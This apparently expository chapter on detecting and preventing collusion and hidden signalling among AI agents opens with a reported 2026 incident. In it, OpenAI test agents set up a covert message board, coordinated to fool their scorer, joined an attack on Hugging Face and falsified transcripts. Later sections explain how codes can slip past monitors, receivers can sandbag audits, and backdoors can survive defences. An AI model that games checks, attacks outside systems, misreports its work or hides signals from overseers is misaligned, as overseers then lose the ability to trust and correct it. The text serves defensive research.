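In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a shared component and began leaving each other messages. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*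 (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two members of METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to fool the program that would score them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. Agents with little chance of passing sometimes ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would give the others information.

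This was a failure of isolation, not evidence that coded language defeated a monitor. The messages were largely readable text in a place nobody was watching closely. Many discussed cheating openly, so a content monitor that read them would have had plenty to flag.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board. In late June, responders investigating a security alert also found one but advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised component offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July with a rebuilt version. By the next day, agents had a new board. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, after it knew what to look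 for.

Lampson's transitivity rule explains the technical failure. OpenAI had confined each agent, but all of them could reach a component that was neither confined nor secure enough to trust. The agents needed that component for legitimate work, so cutting them off from everything would have made the test hard to run. OpenAI has since restricted shared services and put high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network isolation.

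Isolation can't remove what the agents learned in training. OpenAI found that models had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that the training had reinforced this, probably because it also rewarded them for working together through an official tool. An agent could therefore start with an empty memory and still expect that it might be able to reach other agents. This may help explain why a new board appeared so soon after OpenAI rebuilt the component.

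The incident provides little evidence about mixing models. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, also trained by the same company. Agents writing in readable text also don't need a shared code. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", since agents with the same motives will soon be better at finding holes. Her argument is a good reason to change the motives as well, but the repeated warnings show that better isolation and a quicker response could also have prevented much of the damage.

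### Giving the monitor the agents' history

If an operator can't keep agents from building up a shared history, it can give that history to the monitor. The monitor in Dineen and colleagues' tests lacked it. Agents on the OpenAI board, for example, called themselves "poisoned" if they had already seen the answer to their task in a way they thought the scorer would penalize. A monitor could learn this meaning from the earlier messages.

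A full record can also show how a group is organised. METR traced instructions from agent to agent and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with a single coordinator. A monitor that judged each message separately could have flagged the cheating but would have missed this structure.

Reading that much history is expensive. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 in AI model credits, or about $300 per transcript, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They still couldn't check most of the work themselves. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and some adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. A monitor looking for private conventions would have even more to do, since 1,200 agents can form 719,400 pairs. An operator can reduce the amount of history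 to read by clearing agents' memories between tasks.

A monitor also needs a copy of the history that agents can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases it found were small experiments.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the agents' histories contain the private records they worked with. Under FIDES's rule for combining data, if only Ann's doctor may read one agent's history and only Bob's lawyer may read another's, nobody may read a report based on both. The operator could have the monitor issue an alarm with no explanation, but then no one could check whether it was justified.

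Even a complete and accurate history doesn't contain expectations the agents had before they began interacting. When one copy of Gemini 3 Pro turns on the light for another, the second copy can take this to mean "cat" in the first round. The agents never made an agreement, so a monitor that searched every earlier message would find none.

A monitor built on the same model as the agents might share their expectations and so understand the signal. But it might also be inclined to cooperate with them. METR had this concern about its own analysis, which relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no case of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have detected one.

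## What does randomization break?

An operator who can't remove what two agents share may still be able to use chance to make it less useful to them. There are four main ways to do this, and each attacks a different part of the arrangement:

| Use of chance | What it attacks | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise to messages | The signal on its way to the receiver | All of the shared context |
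| Shuffling equivalent options | Agreements and habits tied to labels or positions | Expectations tied to meaning |
| Changing who works with whom | The history that two particular agents share | Habits that all the agents have from training |
| Auditing at random | The agents' confidence that nobody is checking | The code itself |

### Adding noise to messages

Suppose two agents use a spare bit in each message to send a secret yes or no, and a program between them flips that bit a quarter of the time. The capacity of this channel is the most information it can reliably carry per message. If *p* is the flip rate, it is

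C = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Without noise the capacity is 1 bit. At a flip rate of a quarter it falls to about 0.19 bits, but the agents can make up for this by repeating themselves. If the sender puts the same bit in nine messages and the receiver goes by the majority, the receiver is wrong only when the program flips at least five of the nine. With C(*n*,*k*) as in the bridge calculation, the chance of a right answer is

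Σ C(9,*k*) (1/4)*ᵏ* (3/4)⁹⁻*ᵏ* ≈ 0.95, for *k* from 0 to 4

The noise has slowed the agents but not stopped them. Capacity reaches zero only when the flip rate is exactly one half. Above that, a receiver that knows the rate can reverse every bit, as with the loan summaries in which rewriting had partly reversed the signal. A bit flipped half the time is as random as a coin toss, so the operator can delete it if the task doesn't need it, as a restricted format does. If the task does need it, the noise also causes errors in honest work.

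Moderate noise is most useful against a signal that the agents can send only once, because the receiver would then be right 75% of the time instead of always. Agents that can send more than once have to repeat the signal to get it through reliably, which may leave a pattern that a passive monitor can detect. A detectable pattern isn't guaranteed, because Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, constructed codes that look random to any efficient observer without the key and remain readable after noise changes a fixed share of the symbols.

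### Shuffling equivalent options

Suppose one agent assigns each job to one of four identical servers, labelled A to D, and a second agent sees which server it chose. If the agents have agreed on a meaning for each label, every job can carry two secret bits. The operator can prevent this by giving each agent its own random set of labels for every job and having a program translate between them. Whichever label the sender picks, the receiver is equally likely to see any of the four. The receiver can then only guess the meaning, with a one in four chance of being right, so the capacity falls from two bits per job to zero.

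Repetition doesn't help the agents here, because the labels change with every job. The shuffle doesn't affect honest users, since the servers are identical. But the operator must shuffle separately for each agent. If both agents saw the same shuffled list, "the first one on the list" would still work as a code.

Shuffling a list isn't enough to prevent coordination if the names stay the same, because an agent can find a name wherever it appears. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a game in which two agents gained by choosing the same letter. The researchers shuffled the list of letters separately for each agent in every interaction, and the agents still settled on a shared letter.

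A focal point based on meaning survives when the operator changes the labels. Schelling's respondents would have gone to Grand Central Station whether a list called it option 1 or option 4, because they chose it for what it was. Hayler and colleagues gave models a choice between a lever that paid slightly more than the others and one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 relied on the arrow in all six runs, although other models were less consistent. An operator could remove this focal point only by hiding the arrow. But in real tasks, agents often need the description that makes an option stand out. For example, a travel-planning agent can't recommend a meeting place if it sees only "option 4".

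Changing the words can also have unpredictable effects. When Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals in their cat-and-dog game from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", OpenAI's GPT models more often chose the safe option, which was to remove the wall, but two smaller models chose it less often.

### Training agents on shuffled labels

Developers can also shuffle labels during training, so that agents never learn to depend on them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* to help agents cooperate with strangers. They explain it with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

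In ordinary self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. Both copies can learn to pull the third lever, for example, and they score 1 every time. But an agent from another training run may have settled on the seventh, and if it is paired with one of these copies, they score nothing. Other-Play gives each player its own random relabelling of the nine equivalent levers in every round of training. An agent that pulls its third lever then matches its partner only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is the only one that both can always identify, so the agents learn to pull it.

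In general, let *J* be the average score, π¹ and π² the two players' strategies, and φ a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Ordinary self-play looks for strategies that maximise *J*(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises the average over all such relabellings:

E_φ [ *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

A strategy scores well on this measure only if it works with a partner that has settled on different labels.

The researchers tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number, and a perfect score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffled them. Ordinary agents averaged 23.97 with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with separately trained partners. Other-Play raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.32 and hardly changed the average with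 copies. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one.

Other-Play can't remove a code that doesn't depend on the labels it shuffles. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth card, and swapping red and blue doesn't change that code. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to equivalences beyond relabelling. A designer still has to find those equivalences before training can remove the codes that exploit them.

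*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) doesn't need a list of equivalences. During training, an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, but expects the partner to play sensibly from then on. In the paper's cat-and-dog game, a random partner turns the light on equally often for either animal. By design, Bob therefore learns as little from a lit bulb as the sentry in Boston harbour learned from the two lanterns. Alice learns that the light won't help Bob but that he will guess correctly if he can see the animal, so she pays to remove the wall.

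The table gives average Hanabi scores from the two papers. They used different networks, so small differences mean little.

| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with an extra training task | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

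Level 1 assumes a random partner. Giving up conventions lowered the score by about three points out of 25. Level 2 assumes that past actions came from a level 1 agent, level 3 assumes a level 2 agent, and so on, which brings conventions back step by step. In theory every training run arrives at the same conventions, so a monitor could probably learn them by training its own copy.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026) check this separately in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. For each card played, they compare the chance of failure, given only what the rules and hints guarantee, with how often such plays actually fail. Level 1 agents failed 1.57 percentage points less often than expected from the rules and hints alone, compared with 21.68 points for level 5 agents and 26.16 for experienced human players. Level 1 agents therefore do seem to use almost no conventions.

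They also stopped level 5 agents from playing cards in situations where conventions mattered most. Blocking one situation lowered the agents' score only a little, because they used similar meanings in others. Blocking several together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77. Similarly, if an operator closes one channel for a code, the agents may still convey their second meanings through other channels.

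Both methods were built for agents that want to be understood by strangers, and neither paper tested agents that were trying to hide a code. Hayler and colleagues leave adapting the methods to language model training for future work. As a simpler substitute, they gave agents written coordination principles to avoid any signal they could swap for an equivalent one. These principles reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. They also discouraged agents from forming useful conventions during a game, a side effect that might help monitoring. But a written rule only works if agents are willing to follow it, so it offers little protection against agents with a reason to collude.

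### Changing who works with whom

Two agents that always work together can build a private code. Random pairing prevents this only if the agents don't carry what they have learned to their next partners.

In the letter game, Ashery and colleagues paired 24 agents at random, and each agent remembered its last five interactions. With three of the four models they tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Random pairing spread a convention through the population instead of preventing one. Random pairing still helps a monitor, because one code that everyone uses is easier to learn than a separate code for each of the 276 possible pairs.

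Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that such results can't be distinguished from models repeating what they have read about these games. The distinction matters for theories of how conventions arise, but less for an operator, who has to deal with the shared letter either way.

Random pairing also can't remove preferences that come from training. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes later work on a version with two competing words. Above a certain population size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. In a small group, luck in the early rounds can decide the outcome, but in a large one the luck averages out and the model's own bias decides. Separating agents into large groups would therefore not stop the groups from arriving at the same choice. (The large groups were simulations that used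 probabilities taken from real models.)

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what happens when an operator replaces one of two colluding agents. The agents checked each other's work under a rule that they could accept it only after seeing a complete log, but the log was always too long for the messages they could send. Because they earned points for correct verdicts, pairs soon began to accept each other's work without the complete log. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and restarted from it with a newcomer in place of one agent.

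Without the reward, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. An operator who rotated such agents without clearing their memories could spread collusion. Clearing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every case. If the reward continued, fresh pairs often started colluding again, including all 15 pairs with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Random pairing therefore needs to be combined with memory clearing, though neither removes an incentive to collude.

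Using agents that differ from one another may help more. In a simulated market, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language-model sellers charged 22% above the competitive benchmark when they had the same data, but only 7% above when their data differed. Pairing a language model with a simple trial-and-error learning program prevented lasting coordination, because the program couldn't interpret the language model's pricing patterns.

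### Auditing at random

An auditor who knows the private fact behind a message can check whether the two match, which a passive monitor can't do. Doing this for every message would expose all the private records, but the auditor can audit only a random sample. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by suspicious behaviour, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect a check. For this to work, the operator must choose which messages to audit after the agents send them, or at least hide the choice until then.

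If the auditor checks 5% of messages, collecting ten message-fact pairs takes about 200 messages on average. A one-time leak has a 95% chance of going unchecked. Even if the auditor picks that message, a single match proves little, because an innocent sender's spare bit matches the fact half the time.

An auditor can learn much more from each audited message by restoring the agent to its earlier state and replaying the task with the private fact changed, as in a test for noninterference. The auditor can then make as many comparisons as needed from one sampled message, if the agent doesn't recognise the replay. Pandey and colleagues showed that an agent could still defeat a comparison with the private facts by using a fresh secret key for every message.

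Random audits might also deter agents from signalling. If a signal is worth one point to an agent and 5% of signals lead to a penalty, the penalty has to exceed 20 points for signalling to lose points on average. Cahyono's results give reason to doubt that agents weigh penalties this way. Deducting ten points for every unverified acceptance had no significant effect on collusion. When a message also named the violation, the collusion rate fell from 83% to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only from about 100% to 82% and 86% for the other two models. The penalty only cancelled the ten points for a correct acceptance, so a larger one might have worked better. But agents that ignore a penalty applied every time seem unlikely to respond to an occasional one of the same size.

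### Random changes to a backdoored model's input

A backdoor trigger is also a signal, so a defender can try to disrupt it before it reaches the model. In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and takes the majority answer. Researchers first developed this method to protect models without backdoors against small, deliberate changes to their inputs.

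Suppose a backdoor needs three particular words, and the defender deletes each word in each copy of a request with probability 30%. All three trigger words survive in 0.7³, or about 34%, of the copies, so the majority vote returns the normal answer if the model can still understand the shortened requests. But a one-word trigger survives in 70% of the copies, so the vote returns the backdoor's answer. The defender would have to delete more than half the words to change that result, and few requests would still make sense. A trigger that depends on the subject of a request, such as enthusiasm for Harry Potter, could survive almost any deletion that leaves the request usable.

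A perturbation test uses the same slightly altered copies to flag suspicious inputs. If the model approves a loan application but refuses most of its copies, something small in the original may have triggered the approval. The model can also do this with honest borderline applications, so the test will produce false alarms.

Some researchers also add noise to the training data to weaken the backdoor before it forms. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) showed that this could give mathematical guarantees on a small set of handwritten digits, but found that existing methods had limited effectiveness. *RAB* (2020) extended the guarantees to other kinds of model. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applied the idea to language models by training several copies on differently altered data and combining their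 votes. Defenders can use these methods only if they control at least part of the training.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, identify a more basic problem with altering only the input. Suppose a tax office buys a model that flags suspicious returns. The supplier can corrupt the model's answers for one favoured taxpayer's return and every return that closely resembles it, while hardly changing the model's average accuracy. If the office runs slightly altered copies of that return through the model, they all get the same corrupt answer.

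### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In Goldwasser and colleagues' alternative, the defender asks the model about random inputs, rather than inputs near the suspicious one, and uses the responses to work out the answer for the suspicious input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The method requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different inputs.

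The simplest case is a linear function on the whole numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at *n*. For any *x* and *r*,

f(*x*) = f(*x* + *r*) − f(*r*)

Say *n* is 101 and the model should multiply by 3, but a backdoor makes it give a wrong answer for *x* = 20. The defender picks *r* at random and gets 58. The model receives 78 and 58 and returns 32 and 73. Subtracting gives −41, which wraps around to 60, the correct answer for 20. The model never saw the trigger. (It would see 20 only if *r* were 0 or 20, which happens twice in 101 draws.)

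Each input is uniformly random on its own, so the attacker can't steer either one to where the model is corrupt. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, there is at most a 10% chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong. The defender can then use repetition, as the agents did to overcome noise. A majority vote over nine fresh pairs reduces the chance of error to less than one in 1,000.

The method is harder to use when inputs are quantities with limits. Adding a random amount to every entry on a tax return could produce a return no real taxpayer would file, and the model might answer it badly. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a straight line through the suspicious input, so that each point alone looks like a random ordinary input. They extend the line through the model's two answers to estimate the correct answer for the suspicious input, repeat this, and take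 the median estimate.

This makes small errors larger. In the basic version with *n* input features, the model must usually be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) for the final answer to be accurate to within δ. With 20 features, a final answer accurate to within $1,000 requires a model that is usually accurate to within $2.50. A refined version loses less accuracy if the errors in the true data are random and not malicious. The defender doesn't have to ask the model more questions as the number of features grows, and needs no correctly labelled examples.

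The attacker may choose the trigger, which Christiano and colleagues' game didn't allow, but the defender has to know that the task has the right structure. The proofs cover tasks that are close to linear, tasks that are close to a polynomial, and some yes-or-no tasks that a few simple patterns dominate, such as shallow decision trees. For polynomial tasks, the work required rises steeply with the degree. For linear tasks, the practical benefit may be small, because a tax office with a modest number of reliable examples could train its own model. Training from scratch is too expensive for most users on language tasks, but nobody has a comparable rule for those. A defender can't add a random text to a request and subtract the model's answer to that text from its answer to the combination.

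## Can a signal be caught by what it does to the receiver?

An auditor can also leave a signal intact and measure how much it helps the receiver. Suppose the sentry in Boston harbour had known which way the British were going and could have shown the two lanterns to Conant and to an equally clever stranger. If Conant named the right route every time and the stranger only guessed, the sentry would know that the lanterns carried a message, without learning the code.

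### The steganographic gap

This comparison is the idea behind the steganographic gap, the measure that Anwar and colleagues used to train their paraphraser. The auditor chooses a task with known right answers and gives it to the receiver and to a reference reader, which lacks the receiver's shared context. Each does the task with and without the message. If *U* is the share of right answers, the usable information in the message is the improvement it brings:

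*I* = *U*(with the message) − *U*(without it)

The gap is the receiver's improvement minus the reader's. The normalised gap divides this by the receiver's improvement:

(*I*_receiver − *I*_reader) / *I*_receiver = 1 − *I*_reader / *I*_receiver

It is 0 if both gain equally, 1 if only the receiver gains, and negative if the reader gains more.

This measure can tell apart the two senders in the incident-routing example, whose traffic is identical. An auditor can't do that by watching the receiver's ordinary behaviour. Instead, the auditor asks the receiver and a reader without the code to guess the private yes-or-no fact. With the copying sender, the receiver's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, while the reader's stays at 50%. With the coin-tossing sender, neither improves. The test works even if the agents disguise the bit with a fresh secret key for each message, because the receiver has the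 key. The auditor still needs to know the private facts to mark the answers.

Anwar and colleagues also prove a link to Cachin's theory. Suppose half of all letters contain a hidden message and the task is to say which ones. The receiver is always right, so it gains 1/2 over guessing. The best possible reader is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two kinds of letter. The reader therefore gains TV/2, and the normalised gap is 1 − TV. If letters with hidden messages look exactly like ordinary ones, TV is 0 and the gap is 1, so the signals hardest to detect by reading produce the largest gap.

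### Code words and ciphers

Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of their coin-flip model. One reasoned in plain words, one used two code words for heads and tails, and one used those two plus two more. They then tried different versions as receiver and reader.

| Receiver's code | Reader's code | Receiver's gain | Reader's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | None | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
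| Four words | Two words | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Two words | None | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

In the middle row, the notes raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the reader's by 37. The gap is 0.15, and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52, or 0.29. The reader therefore gained about 71% as much accuracy as the receiver. When the same version was both receiver and reader, the gap was close to zero.

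The reader lacked two code words in both the middle and bottom rows, but the gaps were very different. A reader that knows half a code can probably work out much of the rest from context. An auditor therefore has to measure how much a reader understands rather than infer it from the number of unfamiliar words.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the gap grows as more of a message becomes unreadable. They had a model write out its reasoning on school maths problems, then gave the receiver the plain text and the reader a copy with some of the words in a simple cipher. One reader was the same model as the receiver, and the other was a smaller model from the same family. These are the normalised gaps, calculated from their average scores:

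| Share of words in cipher | Same model as reader | Smaller model as reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| 25% | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smaller model's gap started well below zero because it gained more from the plain reasoning. It solved only 15% of the problems without the reasoning, compared with 32% for the larger model, but both solved over 90% with it. An auditor who used the smaller model would have found no sign of a hidden message even with a quarter of the words in cipher.

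In another coin-flip test, the researchers told the reader to decode any code words and made it keep reasoning until it reached a set length. As they raised that length, the gap shrank and the reader stated the code correctly more often. The reader could also see the list of flips and check its guesses about the code against it. If a gap closes only after long reasoning, the auditor should still ask why a supposedly plain message took so much work to understand.

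### A signal that anyone could read

Even without a private code, a message can carry information that its text never states. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from its own summary. In the artificial data, the right decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries weren't allowed to mention. The researchers trained the model to describe applicants of one nationality in a positive tone and those of another in a negative tone.

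The reference reader was the same model without this training. After reading a summary, both models decided correctly about 88% of the time. The summary raised the trained model's accuracy by 11 percentage points and the reference reader's by about 22, because the reference reader was less accurate than the trained model without it. The normalised gap was therefore −1.00. When the task was to name the applicant's nationality, the summary improved neither model's accuracy, and the researchers report a gap of zero.

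These results are correct, because anyone can tell that a summary is favourable. But the summaries were still unfair, because the model was judging people by nationality. The gap detects information that only the receiver can use, so an auditor needs a separate test for bias that anyone can see.

A readable signal can also become private over time. This experiment was based on one by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the model used tone at first but, after much more training, switched to a code that the untrained model read less well. A single measurement early in training could miss this change.

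The measure did much better than paraphrasing on the six signals that Anwar and colleagues planted in other loan summaries. The gap was positive for all six, at 27 to 52 percentage points, whereas the mild paraphraser had removed only one. But about a third of the largest gap came from the summaries' unfamiliar style. The reader had learned from short summaries and decided only 48% of the longer ones correctly. Its accuracy rose to 65% when the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style. An honest sender who writes unusually could therefore cause a false alarm.

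### When can an auditor run the test?

Anwar and colleagues give three conditions:

- The auditor can intercept a message and replay it to both the receiver and the reader.
- The auditor can observe their responses safely, for example in a test environment where their actions have no real consequences.
- The message affects the receiver's behaviour soon enough for the test to measure it.

A model's written reasoning usually meets all three conditions. Human receivers rarely meet the first, since the FCC could not realistically have asked McLeod to react to the same bid twice. AI agents with a long shared history can meet it, but only if the operator has saved the receiver's memory from the moment the message arrived, because a receiver without that memory might no longer know the code. The third condition fails if the receiver stores the information and uses it months later.

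The test also has to include anything else the receiver needs in order to use the signal. Suppose a message reveals only whether a private fact matches a second fact, which the receiver will learn in real use but doesn't know during the test. The message then doesn't help the receiver in the test, so the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any test setting. The missing fact could simply be whether the receiver is being tested.

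A receiver that recognises the test could also do badly on purpose. The researchers argue that this is harder than in most tests, because ignoring the whole message would look suspicious, so the receiver has to match the reader's score. They suggest hiding the reader's identity or using several readers, which should help against crude attempts. But a capable receiver might answer as it would have without the code, and it could do that without knowing who the reader was.

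### Choosing the reader and the task

A reader from the receiver's own model family may also understand the signal, which would hide the gap. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it secretly put backdoors into computer programs. The task was to name the input that would trigger each backdoor. After 5,000 training examples, the trained model named it 87% of the time when it read the enciphered reasoning. The ordinary GPT-4.1 named it 80% of the time, a normalised gap of only 0.10, while GPT-5 named it 30% of the time, a gap of 0.65.

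GPT-5 often returned an empty reply when it saw the cipher, perhaps because of its safety training. Each empty reply counted as a failure, so GPT-5 had not necessarily understood less. An auditor should therefore count refusals separately. The normalised gap can also mislead. After 6,000 examples, GPT-5's normalised gap reached 1.00, but the trained model now succeeded only 24% of the time, and the plain gap had fallen from 0.56 to 0.24.

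The same problem could arise with codes that nobody planted, such as Gemini 3 Pro's reading of a lit bulb as "cat". A reader from another company might not share the code, but it will also differ from the receiver in ability and style. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several readers. If only readers from the receiver's family understand a message, shared training is a likely explanation. If no capable reader understands it, an agreement or a shared history becomes more likely.

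A weak reader can cause false alarms as well as missed signals. In the researchers' example, a message is just a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A receiver that interprets it properly is right 69% of the time, and a reader that always answers "yes" is right 50% of the time, so there is a gap of 0.19 even though nothing is hidden. A reader that is stronger than the receiver can miss a signal because it decodes the signal too, which removes the gap. That helps an auditor who wants to know what the message says, but not one who wants to know whether the agents are using a code.

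The auditor also has to choose the right task. In one experiment, every word of the maths reasoning was in cipher but the digits were not. When the task was to solve the maths problem, the reader did almost as well as the receiver, because the digits were enough to solve it. When the task was to say whether the text contained a remark about being tested, the receiver was right 95% of the time and the reader 50%. The normalised gap for the same text was therefore 0.01 on the first task and 0.99 on the second.

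Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message will help with none of them. Adding a task can only reduce the number of messages that escape detection, so an auditor should start with the most harmful uses of a signal. This fits Schroeder de Witt's argument that one well-chosen bit can do serious damage, because the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, not on how many bits it contains. But a task list is poor protection against a harm the auditor hasn't thought of.

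### Changing the message and watching the choice

An auditor without a reference reader or an answer key can run a simpler test by changing the message and checking whether the receiver's choice changes. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, show why studying the messages alone isn't enough. They trained pairs of agents to play simple games where the payoffs changed every round and the agents could exchange messages before acting. The messages came to predict what their senders would do next, so the agents seemed to be communicating. But changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice 89% of the time in games with two actions, and 99.9% of the time in games with eight.

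The researchers then trained new agents, replacing every message with a random one before delivery. The original messages predicted their senders' actions just as well, although no agent had ever received them. This link arose because one neural network produced both an agent's action and its message. It almost disappeared when the researchers used separate networks.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, distinguishes positive signalling, where messages reflect what the sender knows or does, from positive listening, where they affect the receiver. Finding a private fact in an agent's messages reveals a leak, but it doesn't show that the receiver is using that fact. The leak can still matter, because someone else might read the messages later.

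To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues hold the situation fixed and vary only the message. Write π(*a*|*o*,*m*) for the probability that the receiver takes action *a* in situation *o* after message *m*, and π(*a*|*o*) for its average over messages. The influence of the messages in that situation is

Σ p(*m*) π(*a*|*o*,*m*) log₂ [π(*a*|*o*,*m*) / π(*a*|*o*)]

where the sum runs over all messages and actions. The auditor calculates this for each situation and only then takes an average. Suppose there are two equally common messages and the receiver always obeys them, but the right response to each message is "left" in half of the games and "right" in the other half. Within each game the messages have one bit of influence. If the auditor pooled all the games first, each action would follow each message half the time, and the influence would appear to be zero.

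Changing the message is better than deleting it. A neural network can fail on an input unlike its training data, so deleting a message may make the receiver fail even if the message carried no useful information. The replacement should be a message the sender might plausibly have written.

A change in the receiver's choice shows that the message mattered, but not that its meaning was hidden. If an order for blue chairs is changed to red ones, an honest supplier will send red chairs. The auditor should therefore change only details that shouldn't affect the task, such as replacing "We'd like" with "We want". Rewording can also change a language model's response when there is no hidden signal, so it still helps to compare the receiver with a reference reader if one is available. If such a change raised the receiver's approval rate from 20% to 60% but the reference reader's only from 30% to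 33%, the auditor could reasonably suspect a private meaning. The test can miss a signal if the auditor changes the wrong detail, or if the sender has repeated the signal elsewhere in the message.

### Looking for coordination in the choices alone

Regulators usually can't replay messages to companies, and there may not be any messages. Economists have instead developed tests that look for coordination in what companies do. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, studied auctions in which companies submit sealed bids for public contracts and the lowest bid wins. If the companies are competing, their bids should meet two conditions:

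- Conditional independence: once the economist has accounted for everything publicly known about costs, one company's bid should reveal nothing about another's.
- Exchangeability: a company's bid may depend on its rivals' costs, but not on who those rivals are.

They tested this on 138 road-maintenance contracts in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota from the 1990s. They first predicted each bid from factors such as the company's distance from the site, how busy it was, and how close its nearest rival was. Then they checked whether two companies' bids tended to miss these predictions together. For a correlation *r* over *n* contracts on which both companies bid, the test statistic is

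*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)] × √(*n* − 3)

If the bids are independent, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. The largest company and one of its rivals had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 contracts, which gives a *z* of −4.66. When one bid unusually high, the other tended to bid unusually low, as they might if they were taking turns submitting bids meant to lose.

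Four of the 23 pairs failed this test, whereas luck alone would produce about one failure. Three of the four had met on at most 15 contracts each. One pair failed the exchangeability test, and it included the largest company, whose owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s. A result that extreme would occur by luck 0.4% of the time in a single test, but about 9% of the time at least once in 23 independent tests.

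Bajari and Ye then asked two experienced contractors what profit margins were normal in the industry. Collusion would have implied much higher margins than the contractors thought plausible, so the researchers' final comparison strongly favoured competition. Because the contractors ran companies in the industry themselves, a regulator would want a second opinion on normal margins.

A cost that the economist has overlooked can look like collusion. Bajari and Ye found many more suspicious pairs in their first analysis than in their later one. Contractors told them that a bidder's familiarity with a state's regulations mattered, and most of the test failures disappeared once they added it to the analysis. The tests can also miss real collusion. They look for companies that behave differently from the rest, so a cartel that includes every bidder and raises all prices alike can pass. Bajari and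 Ye knew of no documented cartel that had deliberately passed both tests, but that evidence leaves out cartels that were never caught.

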